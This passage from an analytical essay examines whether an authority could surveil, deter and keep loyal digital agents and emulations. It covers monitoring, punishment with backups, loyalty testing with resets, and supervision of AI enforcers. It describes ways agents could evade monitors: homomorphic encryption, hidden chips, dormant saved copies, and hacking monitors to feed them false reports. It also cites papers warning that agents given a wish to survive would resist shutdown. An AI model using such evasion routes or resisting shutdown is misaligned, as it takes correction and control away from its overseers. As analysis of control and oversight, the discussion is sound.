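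Critics of the panopticon have mostly attacked its justification. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and questions whether we must assume that technology will keep developing. If the post is right about people's motives, the system is less necessary and a larger share of its alarms would be false. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, on the same forum, criticises the proposal more broadly, though its author conceded to a commenter that some of the wording had been "a little sloppy". Bostrom presents the danger of destructive technology as a considerable reason for universal surveillance, but one that other reasons might outweigh.

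Bostrom says little about those other reasons, but he does mention that better social control could help despotic regimes protect themselves from rebellion. A system that can intercept every would-be mass murderer can also intercept every would-be revolutionary, so his argument gives even a well-meaning government a motive to build the same system a tyrant would need to prevent rebellion.

### Agents beyond the watchers' reach

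Surveillance may fail if the agents being watched are much more capable than the watchers. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that a loyal AI may not understand the intentions behind such an agent's actions, or their consequences. Similarly, a novice playing chess against a grandmaster can see every move and still not know who is winning. The authority might therefore have to keep its own systems among the most advanced, possibly by banning any AI superior to them. The ban would have to cover its subjects' research, and the authority would lose whatever the banned systems could have invented.

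For testing new systems, *AGI and Lock-in* suggests a less drastic approach, in which capability grows only in small steps. Several testers, each slightly less capable than the new system but with more processing power, would check every decision it made, in the hope that together they could outdo it. This seems plausible where testers can easily recognise a bad decision after spending enough time on it, but less plausible where recognising the danger takes an idea that none of them would ever have.

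Encryption could also make an agent unreadable. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it, so an agent running this way would look like scrambled values even to the machine's owner. This takes vastly more computing power than running the agent unencrypted, and with present methods nobody could run a brain-sized mind this way at a useful speed. It also doesn't hide that a program is running, so an authority that controlled the machine could switch off any program it couldn't read.

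Hidden hardware is a more serious difficulty, because the owner can monitor only the machines it owns. *AGI and Lock-in* estimates that eight chips from 2022 are enough to run one agent of roughly human scale. An authority that counted every advanced chip as it left the factory would have a good chance of noticing if large numbers went missing, because few factories can make them and running agents use electricity and give off heat. It would be much less likely to notice a few old chips in a cellar. A saved copy that isn't running needs no processor or power, so it could sit on a disk indefinitely.

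The surveillance system would itself be a target for hackers. *AGI and Lock-in* names cybersecurity as its main uncertainty about whether a dominant institution could stop others from destroying it, since some hacks might cause worldwide trouble because power was centralised. An intruder in the monitoring system could see everything the authority saw, and might be able to give the authority false information about what the agents were doing.

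The authority may not need to watch everything. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that it may be enough to control access to military capabilities and ways to escape the institution's reach, and possibly the spread of some ideas. The paper argues that controlling ideas would be much less necessary than in human dictatorships, because a discontented population could do little harm if everyone essential to the regime were loyal. Watching for only a few dangerous actions would also reduce false alarms, since innocent agents are much less likely to try to acquire a weapons laboratory than to complain about the government. But an authority over digital agents would also have to watch for unauthorised copying and the purchase of computers, which ordinary agents might do every day.

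### What digital surveillance has done to unrest

Human governments already use targeted monitoring of this kind. China's Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance programme that the central government began funding in 2001, uses scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations to check people's identities against a list of those the police consider a threat to stability. Xu reports that when someone on the list books a ticket to Beijing to present a petition, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the journey.

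Because the ministry completed the system in some places earlier than in others, Xu could compare counties with and without it. After the first phase, counties with a complete system spent between 3.6% and 11.6% more on public security than the rest, depending on the statistical model. A later phase added street cameras. Pilot counties then arrested about 0.1 more political activists a year than other counties. The average county had only 0.13 political prisoners a year, so this nearly doubled the number. Welfare spending grew more slowly where the system was in place. Xu's theory predicts this, because a government that can identify its radical opponents has less need to keep everyone else content.

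By 2017 pilot and non-pilot counties had about the same number of political prisoners. Xu suggests that the local governments may already have arrested most dissidents, or that citizens may have learned to hide from the cameras. The data can't show which. The first explanation would be evidence that surveillance could secure an authority for a thousand years, and the second would be evidence against it.

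In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tried to measure whether facial-recognition AI reduces unrest, which a rise in arrests doesn't prove. Chinese police buy more of this AI after unrest breaks out, so the researchers couldn't just compare cities with more and less of it. They used the weather instead, because some conditions make protests more likely, especially when there is unrest elsewhere in China. The same weather led to less unrest in places whose police had already bought more AI. An increase of one standard deviation in a locality's stock of police AI reduced the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter, and a similar increase in AI and cameras together reduced it by about half.

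AI bought by other government departments made no such difference, which suggests that police use of AI was responsible. But the estimate for AI alone is fairly imprecise, and in the simplest version of the model it is significant only at the 10% level. Beraja and colleagues also say they do not think China's political stability rests mainly on AI. Even the larger effect leaves half of the weather-driven unrest, although a regime can survive many local protests.

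Some of the benefit of surveillance to rulers may come from watching their own staff. Chinese cities employ grid workers to monitor households and mediate conflicts, and some cities now track these workers by GPS and make them upload live photographs to prove that they are on patrol. Research described by the Population Studies and Training Center (2026) at Brown University found significantly fewer protests in cities that did this. A well-chosen digital watcher might not shirk as human workers do, so the result may be weak evidence of how much an authority would gain by monitoring digital agents.

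Surveillance also seems to work best on visible behaviour. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an eye on the villain*, found that crime fell more steeply in Chinese cities with denser camera networks, especially publicly visible crime. Data from communist Poland suggest that surveillance can even backfire. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) re-examines records of how many secret agents the security service assigned to each municipality in Upper Silesia. Earlier analyses of these records had found that more surveillance reduced individual acts of resistance, such as refusing to work on Saturdays, but increased group protests, which are more dangerous for a regime. Those agents were human informers, though, and people may resent a neighbour who informs on them more than they resent a camera.

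People also behave differently when they know they are being watched. After the public learned in June 2013 how much internet traffic the US National Security Agency was monitoring, visits to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics fell immediately. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) cites this drop in support of a mathematical model in which each person weighs the wish to dissent against the expected punishment. When surveillance in the model is perfect, whether people defy the authority depends on how bold they are, not on how much they want to dissent. The authority then can't tell from a quiet population's behaviour whether it is content or afraid. A ruler who could read internal states could tell the difference, which makes transparency tools more valuable to an authority than any number of extra watchers.

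Fear of surveillance may not last. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that pervasive monitoring in China makes people follow everyday rules, partly because they regulate themselves and partly because they observe one another. But the effect weakens as people get used to the cameras and reassess the risk of breaking a rule. Digital agents could reassess that risk much faster, since one agent that broke a rule without consequences could tell a million others the same day.

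## Would punishment deter an agent that can be copied?

An authority that detects every offence still has to stop agents from offending, and human governments do this mostly by threatening punishment. Death, prison and fines frighten people because people have one life, a limited number of years and a use for money. A digital agent might differ in all three respects.

### What an offender stands to lose

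The standard model of deterrence comes from an article that the economist Gary Becker published in 1968 and later reprinted in a collection as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). He assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility is greater than the utility of using the same time and resources in another way. If the offence brings a gain *Y*, the chance of conviction is *p*, and the punishment is as bad as losing an amount *f*, then the expected utility is

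EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

A risk-neutral agent cares only about the average outcome. If its alternative is to gain nothing, it will offend when Y is greater than p × f.

Suppose the gain is 10 and the penalty is 100. The threat then deters the agent if the chance of being caught is above 10%. At 5%, the expected penalty is 5, so the agent comes out 5 ahead on average, while at 20% it comes out 10 behind.

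An authority could halve the chance of conviction and double the penalty without changing the expected penalty, p × f. Becker observed that this would save money on police and courts. If offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy in his model is to convict very few of them and punish those few very harshly.

Backups undermine this policy by limiting how harsh a penalty can be. Suppose the penalty of 100 is deletion, but the agent has an hour-old backup that it regards as itself and expects someone to run. Deletion would then erase only an hour of its memories, which it might value at 1, so even certain detection would not deter it from an offence worth 10.

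Confiscating the gain would help a little. The agent would get 10 if it escaped and lose 1 if the authority caught it, so the authority would have to catch more than 91% of offenders to deter it, compared with about 9% if the agent had no backup. The authority could instead hunt for the backups and let offenders keep their gains. If it caught half of all offenders, it would also need about a one-in-five chance of destroying each offender's backup.

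Whether a backup counts as survival depends on what the agent believes about itself. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Karnofsky writes on Cold Takes that he would be fine with being vaporised and copied like this. An hour-old backup is a harder case because the last hour is lost, but Shulman suggests that some emulations might think of deletion as no worse than forgetting a night out.

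People who accept this argument in the abstract might still panic when facing deletion, but selection could favour those who didn't. Shulman argues that emulations willing to be deleted would be far more productive, because an operator could save a worker at its peak, run a copy for one short task, and then replace it with a fresh copy. If he is right, a competitive market would fill up with workers whom the threat of deletion would hardly deter.

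AI systems may not care about punishment at all. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that they do not value money or personal freedom by default, so it is unclear how fines or imprisonment could deter them. According to *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026), most deployed systems have no lasting preferences about themselves, and a language model often remembers nothing between calls unless developers build memory around it. Developers could try to give agents a wish to survive so that an authority could threaten them, but this would also give the agents a motive to escape, and both papers warn that such agents would have a reason to resist being shut down.

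A threat can deter an agent that has no fear of death if it targets the agent's goals. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that a competent agent will refrain from an offence if the penalty would, on balance, set back its goals. An agent needs resources, especially computing power, to pursue any goal. The argument does not require the agent to be conscious. It also applies to an agent with backups, because a copy restored from an hour ago would have the same goals and would inherit the loss of resources.

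### Penalties for a single agent

Deletion stops one copy from offending again, and it deters agents who have no backup or do not identify with one. Resetting an agent to an earlier saved state deters it only if it values what it has learned since then. An agent that had spent ten years on a project without saving would lose a lot. But Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, his book about a society of emulations, estimates that they could afford to save a copy at least every five minutes of their own time. An authority that wanted agents to fear deletion and resets would have to restrict backups, which also protect agents from accidents.

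A reset agent remembers neither its offence nor its punishment, so it can't learn from either. If the authority puts it back in the same situation, it will probably do the same thing again. To prevent that, the authority would have to warn it, change its circumstances or reset it to an earlier state in which it was more loyal.

Slowing an agent down differs from imprisoning a human because a year at a thousandth of normal speed would feel like less than nine hours. The agent would not be bored, but it would find that its friends had moved on and its skills were out of date. This could deter an agent with a career or a family, though not one that was mainly curious about the distant future. Slowing also incapacitates the agent, since it can't outmanoeuvre fast police. It is cheap too, because an emulation's running cost is roughly proportional to its speed.

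Becker noted that fines cost society almost nothing beyond the expense of collecting them, because someone else receives what the offender pays, while prisons need guards and buildings. In *The Case Against Efficient Punishment*, Friedman ranks fines as the least costly punishment of the three he compares, followed by execution and then imprisonment, but adds that some offenders can't pay a large enough fine. This could be true of most emulations that offend. Hanson expects competition to push almost all wages to within about a factor of four of the cost of the hardware. A worker with no savings who had to pay a heavy fine could no longer afford to run, so the fine would amount to deletion.

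Where agents do own assets, the authority can take them without knowing who is behind the agent. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) compares this to maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it if the owners never appear. The paper suggests that a court could similarly seize an AI agent's operating capital or "arrest" its software. Seizure would incapacitate the agent and might deter others that had something to lose.

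A ban on copying could deter only agents who want more copies of themselves. It would also be hard to enforce. Shulman expects illegal copying to be far more tempting for emulations than it is for software today, because emulations' labour would make up a much larger share of business costs than software does. Thieves could copy an agent without its consent, so an extra copy would not prove that the agent had broken the ban. The authority would also need another penalty for agents who broke it.

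The authority can apply each of these penalties to the offender alone, which limits resentment among innocent copies. Those copies may still object if they care about the offender or think the authority would have punished them for the same thing.

### Punishing a whole lineage

An agent that doesn't mind being deleted may still care about its *lineage*, meaning all the copies descended from the same original. Suppose the authority fines each of an offender's 1,000 fellow copies 1 unit, and the offender cares a tenth as much about a copy's loss as about its own. The fines are then as bad for the offender as a penalty of 100 units, so a 10% chance of being caught is again enough to deter an offence worth 10. The authority doesn't have to delete any copies, and the other copies now have a reason to watch each other, which they would do well because they know what tempts them.

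Hanson thinks that emulations would trust their clan, the set of all copies of one human, more than people trust their families. He therefore expects clans to become units of legal liability, as well as of finance and politics.

The authority would have reason to keep records on lineages even if it punished only individuals. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974), the economist George Stigler argues that to set an efficient penalty, the state has to estimate, in part, someone's lasting tendency to offend from a sample of their behaviour. He considers heavy penalties unnecessary for first offenders, who may never offend again. But a hundred copies from one lineage could commit one offence each, and every one of them would be a first offender. If the authority recognised them as copies, it could treat the hundred offences as evidence about a single character.

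The inference gets weaker as copies diverge, and so does the case for holding them responsible for each other. After twenty years in different jobs, two copies might have little in common except their childhood memories. A cluster of copies may share one goal or have several competing ones. Arbel and colleagues argue that a penalty that falls on the wrong agent will not deter the guilty one, and that finding the right one is hard when agents can copy themselves, merge and vanish.

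Punishing the innocent also weakens deterrence directly because, as Stigler points out, it narrows the gap between what happens to offenders and what happens to everyone else. The effect on a large lineage could be extreme. Suppose the authority catches half of all offenders and deletes the whole lineage whenever it catches one. If each of the other copies independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of offending in a given year, a copy with no backup faces these risks.

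| Copies in the lineage | Risk of deletion if it obeys | Risk of deletion if it offends | Added risk from offending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 50 points |
| 100 | 4.8% | 52.4% | about 48 points |
| 1,000 | 39.3% | 69.7% | about 30 points |
| 10,000 | 99.3% | 99.7% | less than half a point |

If an authority exterminates a whole lineage for one copy's offence, a loyal copy in a lineage of 10,000 will almost certainly die for another copy's offence, so it can join a revolt at almost no extra risk. Fining the lineage separately for each offence avoids this problem, because a copy that obeys always saves its lineage from one more fine. An authority that holds lineages liable would therefore do better to use fines than extermination.

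The table assumes that copies decide independently. Copies that think alike might all disobey at once, and a copy that realised this might treat its own choice as deciding for all of them. It would then count the destruction of the lineage as a consequence of its own disobedience, so the threat could deter it after all. But if it did revolt, the others would probably revolt too.

### Small offences and large ones

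Harsh penalties for minor crimes can encourage serious ones, even when only the guilty are punished. They can remove what Stigler calls marginal deterrence, the extra penalty that discourages someone from committing a larger offence instead of a smaller one. If the state executes people for minor assault as well as for murder, someone who has committed an assault faces no extra punishment for killing.

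Suppose a digital agent gains 10 from making an illegal copy and 30 from sabotaging a server, and the authority catches half of all offenders. If the punishment for either offence is deletion, which the agent counts as a loss of 100, the expected penalty is 50 and neither offence is worthwhile. But an agent that has already made an illegal copy, perhaps by mistake, can gain another 30 from sabotage without any additional penalty. If the authority instead fines the agent 30 for copying and reserves deletion for sabotage, the expected penalties are 15 and 50, which still exceed the gains. An agent that has already made a copy would then add 35 to its expected penalty by committing sabotage, more than the 30 it would gain.

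This is a strong objection to catching few offenders and punishing all of them as harshly as possible. Stigler concludes that both the penalty and the chance of detection must rise with the seriousness of the offence. Backups make such a scale harder to construct. If an agent loses only 1 from deletion, deletion is hardly worse than a small fine, and the authority needs another threat for the most serious offences.

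### Would the authority carry out its threats?

A punishment is *credible* if the target believes the authority will carry it out after an offence. Credibility is hard to achieve because punishing an offence can't undo it. Suppose the authority has lost 20 units of value to a lineage's sabotage, and would lose another 50 in work if it deleted the lineage. Its total loss is 20 if it pardons the saboteurs and 70 if it punishes them. A lineage that knows this may not believe the threat.

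Large, productive clans would be the hardest to threaten with destruction. Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans, so destroying one could deprive the economy of skills that no other clan had. The threat of a fine would be more believable because the authority would gain by collecting it.

An authority might punish at a loss to frighten others, but the economist Reinhard Selten showed how this reasoning can fail. In his chain-store problem, a company has shops in 20 towns, and in each town in turn a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. A price war would hurt the rival, but it would also cost the company more than sharing the market. Fighting the first rivals seems sensible because it should scare off the rest. In the last town, though, there is nobody left to scare, so the company will share the market, and the rival knows it. Fighting in the 19th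 town can't change what happens in the 20th, so the company will share there too, and the same argument applies to every earlier town. Selten doubted that a sensible company would share in every town.

The argument depends on everyone knowing which town is last. A lasting authority would have no known final year, and it could always expect more potential offenders. Suppose pardoning the saboteurs would encourage someone to cause another loss of 20 every year, while punishing them would prevent these losses. If the authority has a 90% chance of surviving each year, it can expect to rule for nine more years, so its reputation for toughness is worth 180 and it will accept a loss of 50 to protect it. If the chance is only 50%, it can expect one more year, so its reputation is worth 20 and it will pardon them. Threats can therefore lose their force when subjects start to doubt that the authority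 will survive, and weaker threats make it less likely to survive.

The authority could avoid the choice by making punishment automatic. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can sometimes strengthen a threat by giving up the power to back out of it. A ruler of digital agents could do this more thoroughly than any human government by installing a program that deletes offenders and that no one can stop. Subjects would have to be sure there was no secret override. They might check by adapting Shulman's proposal for treaties between mutually distrustful states. In his proposal, inspectors from both sides would run inside an open-source program that everyone could examine and that protected the inspectors from tampering.

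But a program that nobody can stop will also carry out mistaken punishments. An enemy could get a loyal lineage deleted by planting evidence against it, and the authority could not pardon it. Automatic fines would be safer, because the authority could refund them.

### Agents who accept heavy losses

Some agents might ignore even a fully credible threat to kill them. Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either can destroy the other completely by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. That would be a disaster for inhabitants who care mainly about themselves, since each would face a 90% chance of death. But a superorganism, whose members will sacrifice themselves for its aims, could replace the dead as it built new hardware with what it had captured. Shulman thinks it would regard the loss as no worse than its daily deletion and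 replacement of members.

A superorganism cut to a tenth of its former size would need a little over three doublings to recover. Shulman mentions an economy that doubles in perhaps weeks. If the superorganism's population could double every two weeks, it would recover in about seven weeks. In Becker's terms, members' deaths add very little to *f*, the severity of the punishment, however many die.

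The superorganism would still have something to lose. It could no longer pursue its aims if retaliation destroyed all of its members, their saved states and the means to run them. It might also be deterred if retaliation would ruin whatever it hoped to capture. To deter the superorganism, an authority would therefore have to threaten the group's aims, which it can do only if it knows what they are and has the power to frustrate them.

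It is not clear how large such groups would become. In *Shulman On Superorgs* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson replies that organisms and human organisations share values much more fully on small scales than on large ones. Copies that adapt to different jobs may develop different values, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of resources. He also argues that property rights and contracts could give emulations most of the benefits Shulman describes, without such devotion to a group. If he is right, an authority might face many small groups of fearless agents, but probably not a whole civilisation of them.

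### Courts for emulations

Hanson thinks law would in some ways be easier to enforce among emulations. If courts had a copy of a suspect saved just before the crime, they could use it to find out what the suspect knew and intended, which would help distinguish a guilty copy from its innocent relatives. A police officer could make a temporary copy of itself to search private files. The copy would report any violations and then end, so no one would learn what else the files contained. Hanson suggests more efficient law might use prison less and unusual tools more, including blackmail and prediction markets on the outcomes of court cases.

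Emulations in his scenario also agree to be placed sometimes in simulations they can't tell apart from reality. In an unusual situation, they suspect a test and behave especially loyally. Deterrence could then work with a much lower chance of catching offenders in real life. Suppose an agent faces only a 5% chance of being caught in real life but believes that one tempting opportunity in five is a test. If a test always exposes an offender, the agent would expect to be caught 24% of the time, which is enough to deter it in the original example.

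None of this guarantees impartial courts. *Rules*, the book's chapter on law, warns that clans may be even better than today's families at forming coalitions, so legal decisions would need more protection from politics. It also argues that in a very competitive world, weak enforcement would select for cheats. A clan powerful enough to influence the courts could escape penalties that smaller clans had to fear.

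### Threats of pain

Backups protect agents from death, but they also let the authority threaten something worse. Caplan (2016) describes how an employer might make a few dozen copies of a worker, give them life-or-death incentives to excel, and see how much they could achieve. The employer would then threaten every copy with horrible pain for doing any less. An agent that regards all its copies as itself may not mind deletion, but it would have strong reason to fear the torture of a backup.

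Caplan predicts that most emulations would effectively be slaves, and that employers would select them for docility, leaving little reason to fear an organised rebellion. He calls this a great outcome for humans because he doesn't believe that emulations would be conscious or feel pain.

Jan Mikkelsen, one of Caplan's readers, replied that if threats of torture make emulations work harder, it is reasonable to consider them conscious. Software could react to a threat without feeling anything, so this doesn't prove that emulations are conscious. But an emulation would reproduce the processes that lead a human to dread pain, and nobody has shown that it could do so without suffering. If Caplan is wrong, the harm could be enormous, because an emulation running at a thousand times human speed would experience one hour of torture as almost 42 days.

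An authority could choose a penalty without knowing whether its subjects can suffer. Fining an agent or running it more slowly can set back its goals without causing pain. Torture would be cruel if the victims could feel it, and the threat of it would give even obedient agents a reason to want the authority gone, since any of them might be convicted by mistake.

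## Could the enforcers be kept loyal?

Human dictators have mostly lost power to insiders. A digital authority's enforcers would also be insiders, and they would know how its surveillance worked. Punishment would be a poor way to control them because they would be the ones carrying it out. The authority would need police and soldiers who did not want to rebel, and it might get them by finding one loyal mind and copying it.

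### Why competition might favour copies that accept deletion

Shulman thinks market competition would produce emulations willing to die for a common cause even if no government wanted them. Operators could keep copying skilled emulations until wages fell to the cost of running them. A lineage that did slightly more work per hour of computing could then outbid the rest for hardware. Emulations that accepted deletion might do several times as much work, because operators could replace them with fresh copies after each short task. If a job took time to learn, operators could make the copies from a snapshot saved after the emulation had learned it.

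Shulman expects an even larger gain from experiments. An operator could teach one skill to a million copies in different ways, make the next generation from the best performers, and delete the rest. It could also try software changes that mimic drugs or brain surgery. Most of these would leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, so the research would be practical only if the operator could delete the failures. Some improvements would work only on the mind used to test them, and a lineage that accepted such experiments would increase its lead with each round.

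Emulations that refused deletion might eventually be unable to pay for their hardware. A country could protect them by law, but if economies doubled every few weeks, a neighbour with no such law might soon have most of the world's wealth and weapons. Shulman concludes that superorganisms would predominate unless a singleton controlled the selection.

Emulations might accept deletion for several reasons. Some would regard a similar enough copy as survival. Others might care more about a cause than about themselves, such as a soldier who would die for her country a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments. Even an emulation who cared only about her own future selves would have a reason to make them care about each other. An emulation who is about to become two copies, and who values both equally, does badly if they later try to cheat each other.

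The copies would be loyal to their superorganism's shared aims, not to the authority itself. If those aims came to conflict with the authority's orders, the authority would face armed conspirators who trusted each other completely and did not fear death. Because the qualities that make a superorganism a good police force would also make it a very dangerous enemy, the authority would need to choose the original mind very carefully.

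### Testing one mind and resetting its copies

Shulman suggests choosing that mind through exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the running software. Saved states make such tests far more revealing than any test an army can give a human recruit. A tester could start three copies from the same saved state, offer one a bribe, blackmail another and order the third to fire on a crowd, and no copy would know what the others had faced.

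The results would go out of date as the copies gained experience, which is why Shulman wants frequent resets throughout the army, police and bureaucracy. As a rough illustration, suppose that the authority has a billion enforcers, and that each has a one-in-10,000 chance of turning against it on each working day. Without resets, about 306 million would have turned after ten years. With a reset every day, about 100,000 would have turned by the end of any one shift, and they would have only a few hours to find each other and act before the reset removed them all.

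But a reset that erases an enforcer's memory leaves its written notes intact. An enforcer that had come to doubt the authority could leave its reasons in a case file for the next shift. Its replacement would start from the same state as the enforcer those reasons had persuaded, so they could persuade it too.

Short working lives would suit some jobs better than others. A guard can start afresh every morning, but a detective who has infiltrated a group or an official who has spent five years negotiating a treaty can't. Each new copy would have to read the files on earlier work, which would take up a quarter of an eight-hour shift if it took two hours, and the whole shift if it took eight. The authority could save a snapshot of a copy that had already read the files, but testers would have to examine that copy again because it would have had experiences that the original tests did not cover.

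### Would the copies go on sharing values?

In his 2011 reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests that Shulman pictures a mind's values as a small, fixed file that is very easy to copy. Hanson doubts that values are so separate from the rest of a large mind. If they aren't, copies that adapt to different jobs may develop different values. Hanson's evidence is that large groups of people share values less fully than small ones.

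That pattern is weaker evidence about copies than about people, because no nation can return its citizens to an earlier state and no firm has ever hired a workforce that began with identical memories. An authority that deleted every copy after a short shift would also not need to find the ones that had become disloyal. Shulman's proposal therefore deals with most of this objection for short jobs.

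The learning problem Hanson raises remains, because the resets cause it. If a single central emulation allows only brief copies of itself, there may be much less innovation. Copies that worked longer on different tasks would each learn something useful, but there may be no easy way to merge what they learned into one mind. The copy with the best average performance across all the tasks may be much worse at each one than a specialist.

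This weakens Shulman's forecast about markets more than his plan for a police force. In a market, a lineage that learned slowly could lose to one that specialised. An authority with no rivals could tolerate inefficient police, as long as they could still defeat any rebels. But unless the authority also limited what its subjects could learn, police who forgot each day's lessons would be chasing criminals who kept learning.

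Hanson also doubts that an operator who tested for loyalty would find people much more devoted to a group than the members of a good team already are. Genetic and cultural evolution have shaped human team loyalty for a very long time, and he suspects that increasing it further would weaken something else, perhaps mental agility. That guess is reasonable, but nobody has ever been able to choose among millions of slightly different versions of one person, so we don't know how much loyalty an operator could gain before ability suffered.

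Hanson adds that agents with perfectly matched values can still coordinate quite poorly. For example, two loyal copies might command neighbouring districts. If one received a forged report that the other had defected, it might attack, and the other might conclude from the attack that its neighbour was the traitor. They would then fight each other in pursuit of the same goal. To prevent this, the authority would need secure communications and clear rules of command, as a human army does.

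The copies' loyalty also depends on which values they share. One of Hanson's readers pointed out that if every emulation believes the individual is paramount, sharing that belief won't turn them into a superorganism. *AGI and Lock-in* similarly notes that copies of a human brain could end up in conflict because each would pursue its own happiness. If a vain ruler staffed the police with copies of himself, each copy might think that he should be the one in charge.

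Hanson concedes one point that helps Shulman. He expects that all the workers doing a certain range of tasks will often be copies of one intensively trained emulation, and so will coordinate a bit better. Such a group is limited in its range of tasks, not in its number of workers, so one lineage could perhaps supply a billion patrol officers. Hanson's argument is much stronger against a government whose officers, judges, engineers and tax officials must all share the same values.

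### Supervising enforcers who have to learn

*AGI and Lock-in*, which Shulman co-wrote thirteen years after his first paper, considers jobs that take too long for frequent resets. It focuses on AI systems that an institution designs for the purpose, because these are likely to offer more control over goals than emulations do. Its general approach is to limit the power of agents who have learned a great deal and to give the final say to agents who have changed very little.

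In research, for example, an institution could find the smallest change to a trusted AI that would give it the skill it needed. The modified AI might then think about a problem for a long time, while copies who had spent much less time on it had to approve each new insight or design. These supervisors might not understand every step, but they would only need to recognise a catastrophic one.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest starting up the original mind from storage when there are questions about what the institution's goal requires. Suppose the goal is to preserve democracy, and an experienced enforcer wants to suspend elections because voters can now copy themselves. The institution could wake many copies of the original mind to act as judges and brief them separately, with the arguments in a different order each time. If a fair summary of the enforcer's reasoning horrifies the judges,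 the enforcer's values have probably drifted. If the verdict depends on which argument a judge heard first, the process isn't reliable enough to settle the matter.

This arrangement also makes supervision easier. Supervisors could check whether each enforcer predicted the judges' decisions reasonably well and was motivated to act on those predictions, instead of checking whether it fully understood democracy. An enforcer that met an unfamiliar case would ask the judges. Because a single set of judges could fail, the paper suggests keeping several sources of interpretation and resolving their disagreements before anyone acts.

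Testers would also examine working enforcers repeatedly. If the testers were at least as capable as the agent they were testing, they would know which details might reveal a test and could leave them out. With good transparency tools, they might edit the agent's beliefs directly to make it sure it wasn't being tested, then watch what it did. A test might expose the testers to whatever had corrupted the agent, but if even a few of them noticed, they could alert the institution, which could reset both the agent and the testers.

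If there is no safe way to consider an argument, the institution could refuse to consider it. It could train weak AI systems to recognise the argument and keep it from the enforcers, and settle any dispute that depended on it by choosing an option that was clearly not disastrous.

An authority that used these remedies would often mistake learning for drift. A judge from 1900, woken today and given a short summary of modern views on marriage or race, might well conclude that her better-informed successors were corrupt. An institution that wanted to preserve the values of 1900 would welcome that verdict, but the same kind of check would also lead it to reject insights it needed. For example, a supervisor who had never heard of a new kind of cyberattack might reject the only effective defence against it. And if enforcers refused to hear certain arguments, rebels could put those arguments into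 every message they sent, so that no enforcer could safely read their mail.

### What these remedies assume

All this supervision depends on at least one agent having the right goals. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes that designers will be able to give AI systems chosen goals, but acknowledges that nobody could do this reliably when it was published. If the original agent were untrustworthy, a reset would only restore that agent, and a supervisor with the wrong goals would approve the wrong actions.

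Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an established authority could probably solve this problem with enough time and investment. They give several reasons why it may be easier for such an authority than for AI developers today. Human-level enforcers would be enough, so the authority would not have to control anything much cleverer than itself. The enforcers' goals would only have to be similar to its own. And if it had already banned rival systems, its enforcers wouldn't have to be competitive, so it could spend enormous sums on understanding each design.

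Only an authority that is already dominant has the last of these advantages. A group still fighting for power could not compete using slow, expensive and thoroughly inspected agents while its rivals used fast ones, so it might win with agents it did not fully trust and then have to rely on them to enforce the ban. The paper's partial answer is that stability could grow in stages, with an institution first making itself secure for a few decades and using that time to improve its enforcers. This could work, but the institution would depend on its least reliable enforcers at the beginning.

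The goals of designed agents might at least change less than people's. Human goals change with hunger, age and social pressure, probably because such changes helped our ancestors reproduce. A designer who understood how an AI system acquired its goals might be able to leave those influences out. But new information and arguments also change people's goals, and a designer could not leave out information, because an enforcer needs it to be useful.

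Human institutions have often remained stable for long periods even when their staff's private goals were far from the institution's own. An authority therefore wouldn't need complete loyalty from each enforcer, but it would need to keep the disloyal ones from acting together.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate the internal sources of drift it wanted to. They are more confident that it could preserve a record of its goals and defend itself against others. They know of no particular credible objection to total stability, but they have no argument that rules out every possible source of drift. Their claim is about feasibility, and they do not estimate how likely anyone is to do it.

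If designers never learn to give AI systems reliable goals, the authors think the world is more likely to end up ruled by misaligned AI systems than free from lasting rule. The enforcers would then be the authority, and would have to keep each other loyal.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

An institution can remove random drift by asking many agents and following the majority. For example, if 101 judges each decide wrongly in 10% of cases and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong about once in a trillion trillion cases.

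Now suppose that half of each judge's errors come from a shared flaw. The flaw misleads every judge at once in 5% of cases. In the other cases, the judges err independently, at a rate that keeps each judge's total error rate at 10%. A large panel is then far less reliable than before, even though the individual judges are no worse.

| Judges on the panel | Majority wrong if errors are independent | Majority wrong with a shared flaw |
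|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 5% |
| 101 | about 1 in 10²⁴ | 5% |

The error rate can't fall below 5% however many judges vote, because of *correlated failure*, an error that many copies make at once because they share a flaw. Such errors are very hard to notice from inside the panel, since the vote is unanimous in the cases that matter most.

*AGI and Lock-in* proposes majority voting only for drift that is effectively random, and it suggests using agents with slightly different backgrounds. It also warns that error correction in computers depends on errors being independent, which is a fair assumption for small hardware faults but not for a meteor that hits the whole machine. A convincing argument for rebellion would likewise tend to affect many agents at once.

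The paper discusses a form of this drift that might not be an error. If some moral truth exists, or if careful reasoners from different starting points tend to reach the same conclusions for other reasons, then every enforcer allowed to think hard about ethics might abandon its original goal for the same new one. The paper concedes that an institution could then keep a goal of its own choosing only by refusing to do some of the philosophy.

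The shared flaw matters in 5% of ordinary cases. But a rebel who discovered what those cases had in common would bring only cases like them to the panel, which might then be wrong almost every time.

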